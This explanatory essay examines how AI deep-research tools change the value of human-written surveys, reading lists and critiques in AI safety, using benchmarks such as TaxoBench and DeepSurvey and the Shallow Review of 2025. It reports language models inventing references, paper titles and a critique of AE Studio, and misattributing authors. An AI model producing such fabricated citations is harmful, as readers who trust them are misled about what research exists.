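# How AI research assistants change the value of human-written reviews and critiques in AI safety

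## What reviews, reading lists and critiques do for AI safety researchers

AI safety research is the study of how to build and run artificial intelligence systems so that they do not cause serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. A large part of it is alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values. Much of the field grew up outside universities, and its writing is scattered across journals, conference proceedings, company reports, preprints (papers posted before peer review) and online forums. The best-known forums are LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, which opened in October 2018 as a hub for established researchers and a way in for newcomers, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Researchers are drawn to forums mainly because publishing there is fast. In Transformer's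 *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months from submission to publication, and compares three months in AI to three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years are reluctant to wait that long, and many of them already know most of the people they want to reach.

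The AI safety literature is hard to keep up with, so some researchers read it on behalf of others. A survey, or review, finds, condenses and organises existing work on a question. A reading list selects works and orders them for a stated kind of reader. A critique argues that a piece of research, a research agenda or an organisation's work is mistaken or weaker than its authors claim. Language models can now draft all of these. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. How much its drafts change the value of the human-written version depends on what the reader wanted from that version.

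### The jobs inside a survey

*Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (Smyth and Cunningham, 2025) describes the strictest way to find relevant work before summarising it, the systematic review. The reviewers fix a narrow question, state in advance which studies count, and search so explicitly that another team should arrive at more or less the same findings. A meta-analysis then combines the studies' numerical results, which works only when the studies share a method and is often impossible in computer science. Any looser review is called a narrative review.

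Reviews with strict search rules can miss relevant AI safety work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveys only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that this leaves out preprints and discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The rule maintains a standard of quality but excludes the places where much of the work first appears.

Searches can also miss relevant work that uses different vocabulary. *AI Deep Research Tools Reviewed*, a 2025 post, asks which chronic diseases have a prodrome, meaning early signs that come a year or more before diagnosis. Searching for the word brings up mostly neurology and psychiatry, where doctors use the term. Precancerous growths fit the definition just as well, but hardly anyone calls them a "cancer prodrome", so finding them requires searching for the idea rather than the keyword. AI safety has a similar problem. Transformer reports complaints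 from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, keep reinventing existing methods.

Condensing saves readers time, and the saving grows with their number. Chris Olah and Shan Carter set out the arithmetic in *Research Debt* (2017). Suppose each member of a research community spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding each of *N* colleagues. The cost per person is then roughly

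*a* + *bN*.

A researcher who spends ten hours explaining their own work and one hour understanding the work of each of 200 colleagues spends 210 hours in total. If everyone doubles the effort they put into explaining, and this halves the time needed to understand, the total falls to 120 hours. A survey author does this explaining for many other people's papers at once. Olah and Carter call the backlog of missing explanation "research debt". They warn that a good explanation often changes the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Writing in 2017, when only humans could do this work, they therefore thought it could not be handed to non-experts.

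Organising means deciding which pieces of work belong together and what to call them. In *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure*, Nazarovets and Suchikova (2026) argue that reviews historically served this purpose by stabilising a field's terms and giving its members common points of reference. AI safety could use this help, since even the term "alignment" is disputed. In *An Alignment Journal*, which announced a new peer-reviewed venue, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) called "AI alignment" a broad and often contested label. A reader replied that much of the work they had in mind was theoretical AI safety instead, because some of it concerns which systems would be harmless whatever their values. An author who classifies such work as alignment in a survey takes a side in that dispute, even if unintentionally.

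Judging means saying which results hold up, which matter and what nobody has tried. Nazarovets and Suchikova separate descriptive reviews, which summarise what exists, from reflexive ones, which interpret a field and propose where it should go. They rate descriptive reviews as easy for AI to replace and reflexive ones as hard. ESCP, a business school, reports a similar conclusion from Krlev and co-authors, who expect human reviewers to spend less time verifying sources and more time deciding what matters. The distinction is useful, but the rating is weaker than it looks because the direct comparisons that Nazarovets and Suchikova cite for it date from 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since.

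The distinction is also less sharp than it looks, because even a descriptive review requires judgment before any summarising begins. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?* that somebody has to decide what to include, how to frame it and what is missing.

A researcher with a reputation to lose vouches for a survey by signing it. Readers can then rely on parts of it without checking them, because they assume the author has read the papers and would be embarrassed by a bad omission. Vouching is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the text. If a known expert signs only one of two identical surveys, readers can rely more on that one.

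AI safety research is short of independent verification. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes coding at least 30 alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice, and reports that none of the papers coded in its pilot showed independent verification. A pilot gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is, and an unverified paper can still be correct. But readers often have little to rely on except the judgment of someone who has examined the work closely.

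Surveys also benefit the people who write them. Tay notes that doctoral students write review chapters partly because struggling with definitions and gaps prepares them for original research. *AI Deep Research Tools Reviewed* says its writer likewise expects to keep learning things first-hand, in order to make connections and notice what to do next. A tool can produce a survey for others to read, but the person who would have written it then misses these benefits.

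### Selecting, ordering and objecting

A reading list contains almost no prose, so nearly all its value lies in selection and order. Selecting mostly means leaving things out. A bibliography on interpretability might list 300 works, but a newcomer with two free weekends needs perhaps six of them. Order matters because some papers make sense only after others, and because an early enthusiastic paper reads differently to someone who has already seen the rebuttal. The right choices depend on the reader, since a list that suits a mathematician changing fields would bore an engineer who trains models for a living.

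The number of people who need such lists is rising fast. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years. The founders of the Alignment Journal, the venue that MacKinlay and Riedel announced, plan to give readers similar help by publishing a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper. In this short public note, a reviewer will give the paper's strengths and caveats and say who would find it worth reading. The founders hope most reviewers will sign their abstracts, which would show readers who is vouching for the paper.

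The parts of critique also call for different skills. The critic first has to find an error, such as a gap in a proof, a missing control or a conclusion broader than the data supports, and then judge how much it matters. Most papers contain mistakes and most mistakes change nothing, so a list of 20 objections that doesn't indicate which one is fatal leaves most of the work to the reader. The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria similarly require authors to display caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary.

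Last, a critique needs people to listen to it. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) with the studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which hopeful researchers read too much into what they saw. The paper points out a pattern of over-interpretation and weighs how much it matters, still taking the risk seriously and calling for more careful claims about it. A reporter at Vox wrote about the argument, which brought it to a wider audience than many sound objections reach.

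Researchers disagree about where work gets the best criticism. In the comments under the LessWrong post *Publish or Perish*, a writer who came to the forum from neuroscience calls waiting for peer review an "insane slowdown", because experts on a forum argue in public and immediately. The Alignment Journal's founders agree that forums are fast and that a few posts get close scrutiny, but say that work outside the most popular posts often gets no expert review. Both can be true, since the commenter is describing posts that people respond to. The journal's editors welcome refutations of published results, but MacKinlay and Riedel's team said in early 2026 that it had no plans yet to take replications of empirical work, so a critic who reruns an experiment to challenge its result would have to publish elsewhere.

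### The machine baseline

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, work through several steps with uncertain outcomes and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A deep research tool is a language model that searches repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a cited report.

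A deep research tool differs from an ordinary search engine because it searches repeatedly. Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, explains that the tool combines keyword search with search by meaning, uses a language model to judge whether each result is relevant, follows citations, and then searches again before writing a report. Tay thinks the report is best used as a map of an unfamiliar area for someone who then goes and reads. Some of these tools will also propose a reading order, with reasons and alternative routes. *AI Deep Research Tools Reviewed* tested five tools in 2025, which took between two and 15 minutes each. They did not replace the reviewer's own reviews, but they were a decent "better-than-nothing" option when there was no time for a proper one.

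The machine baseline is the quality a reader would get from AI tools alone if the human author had not done the work. The marginal value of a survey, reading list or critique is how much better off one more hour of human work makes readers, compared with that baseline.

A piece of writing can be excellent and still save its readers very little time. Suppose someone spends ten hours writing a guide to travelling from Lyon to Lisbon by train. Thirty people use it, and it saves each of them two hours of studying timetables. That is 60 hours in all, or six for each hour of writing. Now suppose all 30 have a phone app that plans the journey and saves them an hour and 50 minutes without the guide. The guide is just as accurate as before, but it now saves each traveller only ten minutes, or half an hour in total for each hour of writing. If the writer had instead ridden the route and discovered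 that the evening connection usually leaves before the incoming train arrives, the app would have done little to reduce the value of that discovery.

The baseline depends on who is using the tool and what they want to know. One reader of *AI Deep Research Tools Reviewed* tried the method on a question about exercise but clicked on the wrong feature, and got an answer to a different question, with an invented study among the sources. A competent human survey would have had high marginal value for that reader at the time. The subject matters too. Tay notes that academic deep research tools mainly search collections of scholarly work. These may hold few of the forum posts that AI safety researchers rely on. The baseline also rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a survey may no longer be worth writing by the time it is finished.

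### Experiments or critique

AI already does part of the work on some AI safety surveys, including the Shallow Review of 2025. If synthesis comes to need little human effort, should researchers spend more of their limited time on experiments or on critique?

The argument for critique is that easier writing means more papers and surveys, all of which need checking, and expert checking is scarce. The Alignment Journal's founders expect to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per report, and suggest that researchers might spend anywhere from none to a quarter of their working hours on reviewing. The argument for experiments is that they produce facts that were not in any literature for a tool to find. The choice between them depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up the least other work by doing a task, and not just on whether people still do it better than AI.

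But the case for critique assumes that models are bad at it. If they can find and weigh errors nearly as well as an expert can, then an hour of human criticism has the same problem as the railway guide. The Alignment Journal's founders single out Refine.ink, a service that produces a report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50, and they are considering giving such reports to their human reviewers. They say people generally consider Refine.ink's reports much better than an ordinary chatbot's. This doesn't show how the reports compare with those of a reviewer paid $2,000, so the assumption that models critique poorly still has to be tested.

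## How AI tools write literature reviews, and how good the reviews are

AI tools usually write literature reviews in stages. They turn the topic into searches, collect papers, read them, sort them into groups, draft the text and check the citations. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a paper that the search misses can't appear in the review.

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) describes one such system in enough detail to follow from start to finish. In the version dated 30 September 2026, the system takes about 23 minutes and 47 cents to write a survey, which cites 68 papers on average. It runs on MiMo-V2.5, an openly available language model. The surveys are meant mainly for other AI agents, although the developers also tested them on people.

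### Planning the search and finding papers

Query planning turns a topic into a set of searches. It goes wrong when the searches are vague or, as in the prodrome example, stick to one community's vocabulary. Tay, whose library has subscribed to the deep research tool Undermind since 2024, asks disappointed users which queries failed. The failed queries tend to be broad questions that cross disciplines or concern relationships the literature hasn't explicitly named. Users complain that the tool interprets such questions too narrowly.

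Agents that can revise their searches as they go have similar trouble. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes full records of what agents did at each step, using GPT-5 to classify the errors. Some of the tasks required finding an obscure fact on the web. On 100 such tasks from the BrowseComp benchmark, MiroThinker-30B made ineffective queries in 47 runs and GPT-5-mini in 41. On another benchmark, XBench-DS, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence in 75 of 100 tasks, while MiroThinker did so in one. Finding a fact is a different job from surveying a field, but stopping early would do at least as much damage to a survey, because readers can't tell from a short list of papers what is missing.

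To retrieve papers, DeepSurvey first searches Semantic Scholar, a scholarly search engine, and discards off-topic results. It then adds papers that cite, or are cited by, the remaining results. This adds far too many papers, so a filter that needs little compute compares titles and abstracts with the topic, and a language model ranks the papers that are left. When Yang and colleagues replaced this whole process with a lookup in a fixed database, the surveys' average quality score fell from 8.3 to 6.0 out of 10. Removing any other stage lowered the score less. A language model gave these scores, so they are better for comparing versions of the system than for judging how good a survey is.

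Some retrieval failures are more mundane. Yu and colleagues found that websites blocked MiroThinker as a suspected bot in 392 of the 4,666 steps it took on the BrowseComp tasks. In another 434 steps it used the wrong tool, often by pasting a web address into a search engine instead of opening the page. Only 22 steps involved badly formed commands that the software couldn't read.

### How much of the literature the tools find

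*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the relevant papers such tools find. It uses 72 highly cited surveys about language models, each with a figure that sorts the literature into a tree of categories, known as a taxonomy, and matches 3,815 cited papers to those categories. In the retrieval test, an agent gets only a survey's topic and has to list the relevant papers. The benchmark compares this list with the papers that the human experts cited. It came out in January 2026 and now includes newer models.

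They use three standard measures. Recall is the share of the experts' papers that the tool found. Precision is the share of the tool's papers that the experts also cited. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose an expert survey cites 50 papers and a tool lists 30, ten of which the survey also cites. Recall is 10/50, or 20%, and precision is 10/30, or 33%. F1 is then 25%. A tool could get perfect recall by listing every paper ever written, or perfect precision by listing only one paper that the survey cites, but its F1 would be close to zero either way.

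The seven original agents ran in November and December 2025. The last three rows of the table come from a later test with 2026 models.

| Agent | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Grok DeepSearch | 12.8% | 29.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 15.2% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 6.6% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek Search | 4.6% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
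| Qwen Deep Research | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Doubao Deep Research | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol with web search | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max with web search | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| Kimi-K3 with web search | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |

The best agent of 2025 missed almost four out of five papers that the experts cited. Newer models found slightly more, mostly by listing more papers. The expert surveys in the set cite 53 papers on average. The o3 agent listed 35 papers, 11 of which matched the experts' citations. Qwen3.8-Max listed 171, with about 13 matches, so a reader would have to look through 136 more papers to find about two more matches.

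These numbers make the tools look worse than they are. No human took the retrieval test, and two experts who surveyed the same topic would cite different papers. Nobody knows whether the second expert would match 90% of the first one's list or 40%. Precision is also understated because a relevant paper published after the human survey counts as a mistake. This happens more often as the surveys age, so it probably lowered the 2026 models' scores more than those of earlier models.

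The agents also got different instructions. Three of the weakest, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, could only list papers on the preprint server arXiv. Because of a template error, Gemini's instructions said that every topic belonged to "LLM alignment". In the later test, Zhang and colleagues described each topic in neutral words instead of giving the survey's title, and told the models not to copy existing surveys. The fall in F1 from o3 to the newer models is therefore weak evidence that the tools got worse. There is also little sign that they got much better at picking the papers experts choose.

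Tools do better on narrower questions. Tay found that in about eight minutes, Undermind retrieved between 30% and 80% of the studies listed in published systematic reviews. Such reviews have strict inclusion rules and an established vocabulary, which leave less room for two competent searchers to disagree. The company's own figure for Elicit, a tool that now focuses on systematic reviews, is 85% recall with Claude Opus 4.6, reported in February 2026. Most questions in AI safety are closer to the broad surveys in TaxoBench, and they are harder still because some of the relevant work is in forum posts, which TaxoBench's instructions didn't ask for.

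### Reading the papers

In the reading stage, DeepSurvey reads each paper's full text and records its contributions, methods, experiments, assumptions and limitations. When Yang and colleagues gave it only abstracts, the score for depth fell from 7.9 to 7.2 out of 10, while the other scores changed less. This makes sense, since abstracts rarely mention that an effect disappeared in the larger model, or that the authors tried four prompts and reported only one. DeepSurvey also examines the code published with some papers, which often contains details missing from the text. Without that step, the depth score fell to 7.7.

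Tools often read less than they appear to. DeepSurvey uses abstracts when it can't get the full text. Yu and colleagues found that in 20 of 100 BrowseComp tasks, GPT-5-mini relied on snippets in search results without opening the source.

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, found that OpenAI's Deep Research sometimes paraphrased an existing review instead of going to the original study. The result can still be accurate, but any mistake in the older review carries over into the new one, where it gets a new citation.

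### Sorting papers into a taxonomy

In the grouping step, a tool uses the notes to create categories and sort the papers into them. DeepSurvey looks at all the notes before proposing themes, assigns papers to them, and checks for papers it left out or made up. Within each group, it records which papers extend or replace others and builds tables comparing them. Without this analysis, a survey tends to become a list of summaries, and the depth score falls from 7.9 to 7.3.

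Zhang and colleagues test sorting separately from searching because a poor taxonomy could result from failing at either task. An agent that found 11 of 53 papers can't reproduce the experts' categories, even if it sorts those 11 perfectly. Scoring only the papers that each agent found doesn't solve this. The top score on that measure went to Doubao, which had found an average of 1.7 relevant papers per survey and so had almost nothing to sort. In the separate test, each model gets the titles and abstracts of exactly the papers that the experts cited. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models at their lowest and highest reasoning effort, for a total of 16 configurations.

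One measure, the adjusted Rand index, looks at every pair of papers and asks whether two groupings agree on putting them together or apart. It then corrects for luck:

ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (maximum agreement − agreement expected by chance).

Identical groupings score 100% and random ones about zero. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 34.9%, and GPT-5.6-sol lowest, at about 22%. At the higher effort setting, three models improved and five got worse. GPT-5.6-sol scored six points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, because it split the papers into too many small categories.

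People also score low on this measure, so 35% is less poor than it sounds. Two annotators who had a background in the field but hadn't written the surveys sorted the papers for ten of the 72. Their groupings agreed with each other at only 23%. On the same ten surveys, the models agreed with the published experts at 36%. There are many reasonable ways to group 50 papers, and this measure can't show that people do it better than models.

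The models differed from people more clearly in the shape of their trees. The experts' taxonomies averaged 4.86 levels and the two annotators' trees were about as deep, while the 16 configurations averaged between 2.99 and 3.97 levels. When Zhang and colleagues gave the older GPT-5 a target depth, it reached 4.86 levels, but two thirds of its lowest categories contained only one paper, compared with 17% in the experts' trees. Its adjusted Rand index also fell from 29% to 15%.

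To score the whole tree, Zhang and colleagues compare the chain of category names above each paper in the experts' taxonomy and the model's. They add up a penalty, *J*, which increases as paired names differ more in meaning and goes up by one for every unpaired level. Each paper's score is 1/(1 + *J*). If the experts file a paper under "agents, actions, tool use, tool creation" and a model files it under "agents, tool use", two levels are unpaired, so *J* is at least 2 and the score can't exceed a third, even though the remaining names match exactly.

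Since the models build shallow trees, this measure lowers all their scores about equally. They scored between 28% and 30%, barely above the 27.5% for a tree with no organisation. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for depth, the annotators averaged 54% on their ten surveys, and Kimi-K3, the strongest model on those surveys by adjusted Rand index, averaged 41%. The annotators scored higher on all ten.

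This is the best evidence in TaxoBench that people organise a literature better than models do, but it has two weaknesses. First, the measure mostly rewards choosing the same category names as the experts. Shuffling papers at random among the experts' own categories still scored 77%. Second, the annotators may have remembered some of the answers. The paper prints one annotator's tree, and it matches the published taxonomy almost branch for branch. Both even file a survey of knowledge graphs alone under long-term memory. The annotators were told not to look up the surveys and to flag any whose structure they remembered, but these are highly cited surveys in their own field. The models have probably seen many of them in training as well, which makes the comparison harder to interpret in either direction.

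### Drafting and checking citations

Drafting turns the groups and notes into text. DeepSurvey writes an outline, assigns papers to each section, and writes each subsection from its assigned papers only. This keeps the model from adding inaccurate references from memory. After every paragraph, the system checks the citations against the assigned papers, and a failed check triggers a rewrite. Finally, one part of the system reviews the whole draft while another revises it, until the draft passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

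These controls nearly eliminate references to papers that don't exist. In the full system, 99.6% of citations matched a real paper in a usable format. When Yang and colleagues removed the outline and the citation checks, the share fell to 61%.

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Yang and colleagues check for this with citation recall, the share of cited claims that their references support. Despite its name, citation recall doesn't measure how many of the relevant papers the tool found. Citation precision is the share of references that contribute to supporting a claim. A reference counts if the claim is supported and the reference either supports it alone or is needed for the other references to support it.

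DeepSurvey reached 63% citation recall and 57% citation precision. At that recall, a survey with 200 cited claims would have about 74 that its references don't support. The same language model wrote the surveys and judged the citations, but judges from other model families gave similar recall, 62% with GPT-5-mini and 54% with Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison covers five automatic systems and no human-written surveys, so we can't tell from it how many of a careful researcher's citations would pass.

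All five systems ran on the same language model, yet their citation recall ranged from 19% to 63%. The quality of an AI-written review therefore depends heavily on the steps around the model. Someone who asks a plain chatbot for a survey and someone who uses a specialised system may reach very different conclusions about what AI can do, even if both judge their results accurately.

Unsupported claims were also the most common error in one of the two deep research systems that Yu and colleagues examined. Each system wrote reports for 100 research tasks, and GPT-5 checked the records for three kinds of error. Step Deep Research, which runs on the model Step-3.5-Flash, made claims that its evidence didn't support in 80 reports. In 23 reports, it overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source. Only 13 reports had none of the three errors.

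Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, did better, with 44 clean reports and 25 that contained unsupported claims. Its main problem, which occurred in 51 reports, was drifting from the request as it gathered more material. A reader who knows what they asked for can notice this drift much more easily than an unsupported claim, which looks like any other sentence.

GPT-5 made the classifications, judging its own reports in one of the two cases. The tasks were general research questions, not academic surveys. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these error rates are out of date as a guide to the best current tools, even though the analysis is recent. They do show that two systems can fail in almost opposite ways on the same tasks, so experience with one is a poor guide to where to look for mistakes in another.

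### What expert readers made of the results

Expert readers have been positive about machine-written reviews for longer than one might expect from the error rates. In February and March 2025, Ong and colleagues tried four tools on a subject they knew well, oculomics, which is the study of what the eye reveals about the health of the rest of the body. Perplexity's review was too general, Gemini's lacked depth, and the agent Manus reported citing nearly 300 papers, many of which were missing from its reference list. OpenAI's Deep Research, then running on o1 pro, did best, so they gave its reviews to experts and non-experts to assess.

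Non-experts struggled to tell the review from a human one. The experts found it readable and mostly sound, and one thought a mid-tier journal would probably accept it as a first draft. But they also found references to articles that don't exist, some credited to real researchers. The text described clinical trials that never happened and wrongly claimed that no AI device in the field had regulatory approval. The longer reviews had fewer citations towards the end. A non-expert would have had trouble noticing most of these problems.

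These reviews are a year and a half old, and the models that wrote them are several generations out of date. DeepSurvey's results suggest that good engineering has largely fixed the problem of invented references. The experts also complained that the reviews paraphrased the literature without adding any ideas. That complaint may hold up less well than it seems, since one of them admitted that most human narrative reviews don't offer much synthesis either and "are not as good as this".

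Yang and colleagues later compared surveys generated by DeepSurvey with published human surveys on the same six topics. For each topic, four volunteers, who were students and researchers with experience in the relevant fields, chose between the two surveys without being told where either came from. They preferred DeepSurvey overall in 20 of 24 judgments (83.3%) and for depth of content in all 24. For writing quality, they preferred DeepSurvey in 12 judgments and the human survey in ten, with two ties.

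With only 24 judgments, the overall result would have a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 93% even if the judgments were independent. The real uncertainty is larger because four readers judged each pair of surveys, so one unusually weak human survey could account for four of the 20 wins.

The comparison also depends on which human surveys were chosen. All six date from 2025. Four cover agents or reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it), one covers models that control robots, and one covers wireless communication. They had between 56 and 576 citations, which shows that people used them but not that they were the best available, because a survey in a fast-moving field can collect citations by being early. DeepSurvey ran later and could use papers published after the human surveys. Yang and colleagues removed the matching human survey from the papers it could use, but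 they mention no cut-off date in their description of the test, and DeepSurvey could still have had access to other surveys of the same topic.

Yang and colleagues also built the system, chose the topics and wrote the criteria. Their definition of depth includes fine technical detail and concrete suggestions for future work, both of which they designed DeepSurvey to supply. A human author who left those out to keep the survey readable would lose on depth, even though many readers would welcome the choice. Still, blinding removed the most obvious source of bias, and the result is reasonable evidence that a good system can write surveys that knowledgeable readers like at least as much as popular human ones on similar topics. An independent team would need to repeat the study with more surveys before anyone relied on the 83.3% figure.

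More importantly, the readers said which survey they preferred, and their instructions didn't ask them to check the citations. The oculomics experts caught errors because they examined the claims and references closely. A survey could win on depth by making many specific claims, even if the cited papers don't support them. DeepSurvey's unanimous win on depth is therefore compatible with its 63% citation recall.

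### Will only interpretive reviews keep their value?

According to Tay, Galli and colleagues predicted in 2024 that AI would turn descriptive reviews into a commodity, while reflexive reviews would keep their value because they need imagination and abstraction. Tay finds this plausible but thinks it underestimates descriptive reviews. A review can't describe a field faithfully if it has missed half the papers, and an interpretation based on the remaining papers has the same gaps. Finding the right papers can take an expert's judgment.

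The prediction about price has already come true. A survey that might take a researcher weeks now costs less than a dollar, and many readers can't tell the difference. But the evidence supports Tay on quality. Agents find at best about a quarter of the papers that experts cite, and DeepSurvey's references fail to support more than a third of its cited claims. The cheap surveys therefore resemble descriptive reviews only to readers who don't check them.

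Leaving out some papers does little harm in a rough overview of a field, as long as the overview covers the main lines of research. Omissions matter far more to someone who wants to write that nobody has tried a certain method, because a single missed paper that tried it would make the claim false.

Tay expects search to be the easier problem to solve, through more computing time, better access to paywalled papers and purpose-built tools. Elicit's figure of 85% fits that expectation for narrow questions. On broad questions, the 2026 models in TaxoBench gained at most four percentage points of recall over o3, although the comparison is rough because the instructions differed.

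The other half of the prediction, that interpretation will stay human, has less support than its popularity suggests. DeepSurvey did best on depth, which includes critical analysis and new insights, and worst on writing, the opposite of what the prediction implies. The test was small and its criteria favoured the system, but the result hardly suggests that readers want a human for the interpretive parts. Many highly cited human surveys may themselves be mostly descriptive, in which case DeepSurvey beat them at interpretation because they contained little of it. Results for an earlier system, OpenScholar, fit the prediction better. Tay notes that experts preferred its answers to those of PhD-level writers between 51% and 70% of the time, and that it did better on coverage and organisation.

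Models tend to divide up a field in the same way, which is a stronger reason to expect human interpretation to keep some value. On the ten surveys that people also sorted, the models' groupings agreed with one another at 46% on the adjusted Rand index, compared with 23% for the two annotators. Including each model at two effort settings may have raised the models' figure, but the models came from seven families. The result fits a complaint from Neal Haddaway, an evidence synthesis specialist whom Tay quotes, that AI tends to focus on the dominant topics in a literature and misses small but important ones.

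A reader who wants a second opinion on how AI safety research fits together may therefore learn little by asking another model. A person is more likely to organize the research differently. TaxoBench can't show whether that different organization is better, because it scores each taxonomy by how closely it resembles the one experts published. A taxonomy that improved on the experts' categories would lose points.

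## An AI safety survey made with language models: the Shallow Review of 2025

The systems in the previous section write whole surveys by themselves, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) used language models for only some of the steps. Arb Research, founded by Gavin Leech, publishes this index of the field every year. The third edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, meaning lines of work that share methods, aims or people. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, explained that such an index is useful because nobody can direct effort well without knowing where it already goes, and AI safety researchers had little common knowledge of which projects others had started, renamed or abandoned.

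The team calls the review shallow because its members aren't specialists in most of the areas they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. That makes around 140 hours for 70 entries, plus the time they spent collecting links and checking the draft.

### How the team divided the work

According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post under the heading "AI". They searched for "steerability" because some academics prefer that word to "alignment". They also used link collections that four other people maintain, several conference pages and a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter.

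This method partly avoids the problem of searching with the wrong terms. If one of the 120 researchers writes a relevant paper, the team collects it no matter what words it uses. But somebody has to know the field well enough to name the 120, and the team can still miss a newcomer whose work uses unusual terms.

The team had collected around 300 links by hand when it decided to automate part of the job, and the collection grew to about 3,300 candidate links. It wrote software to gather pages, then used language models to extract details about each item, discard irrelevant ones and provisionally assign the rest to agendas. Models also helped with the final formatting. The team gave the models one simple task at a time and says it watched the results closely.

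The automated filter had "systematic omissions", so the team set it to keep anything that might be relevant. People then went through everything it had kept, reclassified it and added many links it had missed. The team suspects that models become less thorough on long, repetitive jobs, as heavy users often report, but knows of no proper study of this.

People also designed the categories and wrote the entries. When an agenda seemed to have produced nothing that year, they usually asked its researchers whether the review was missing anything. They asked ten friends in AI safety to review the draft of about 80 pages, and later asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

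For example, one entry covers sparse coding, which tries to break the activity inside a neural network into simpler features that a person can interpret. The entry includes the agenda's theory of change, meaning how the work is supposed to make AI safer. In this case, once researchers can separate a model's activity into its basic parts, they can look for the parts involved in deception. The entry also lists nine researchers, 44 outputs and five critiques, and includes an estimate that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work on the agenda full time. Other fields cover who funds the work, the type of research, which classic alignment problems it might solve and how difficult it assumes alignment to be.

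The critiques may be the most useful field for a newcomer, but they were hard to collect. The team followed links back to LessWrong posts, checked Google Scholar for papers citing a given work, and searched by hand. They found that technical critiques are fairly rare, and they warn that their coverage is probably poor despite these searches.

### The invented papers

One entry covers the "neglected approaches" agenda of AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. A reader involved in that work commented that the entry listed all three of its papers under titles that didn't exist, including "Learning Representations of Alignment". The links were correct and led to real AE Studio papers with different titles.

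The entry also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". The reader couldn't find this critique, and the link to it didn't work. The link's address contained the words "example critique", which suggests that a model had filled in a template and nobody had replaced the placeholder. The reader thought the whole entry looked like model output that reviewers had failed to catch, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

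The team corrected the entry. Its current version on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists the three real papers and no critique. The comment thread contains no reply to the reader, explanation of the error or count of similar ones. Someone else asked how much AI had helped with the post, and a team member answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to the notes on method. The answer and the notes could both be accurate if people wrote the prose while a model supplied some titles and links, but a reader can't tell from the notes which fields came from a model.

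At least one other entry, "Synthetic data for alignment", names the wrong authors. It credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Said Boulite and colleagues, while the review's entry on inoculation prompting credits the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. The review also credits a paper on unsupervised elicitation to Haotian Jiang in one place and Jiaxin Wen in another. The synthetic data entry lists both Wichers and Wen as researchers, so the wrong names probably got in when software matched papers to authors. These mistakes were still there in mid-2026.

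Two faulty entries out of about 70 is only a lower limit, because nobody has published a full check. A wrong title above a working link only briefly confuses a reader, but an invented critique could lead a newcomer to think that somebody had examined AE Studio's approach and found it dangerous. Deleting it was right, but readers could easily take the empty field that replaced it to mean that no critiques exist, when the team may have missed some.

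The error is a weak reason to do such work by hand, because software would probably have caught all the mistakes above. It can open each link, compare the title and authors on the page with those in the entry, and flag any mismatch. DeepSurvey matched nearly all its citations to real papers, which suggests that such checks work well. The people who looked over the Shallow Review missed the invented papers, which isn't surprising when an entry gets two hours and a reviewer is skimming 80 pages. Software would have more trouble catching a real paper filed under an agenda it has little to do with, so a specialist's quick look is worth more there.

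### What a model could do today

Someone repeating the project now could leave most of the collecting and summarising to models. The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a similar project, a database of papers that one person compiled with Anthropic's model Claude. That person was still working out how to include LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs, which the Shallow Review already covers.

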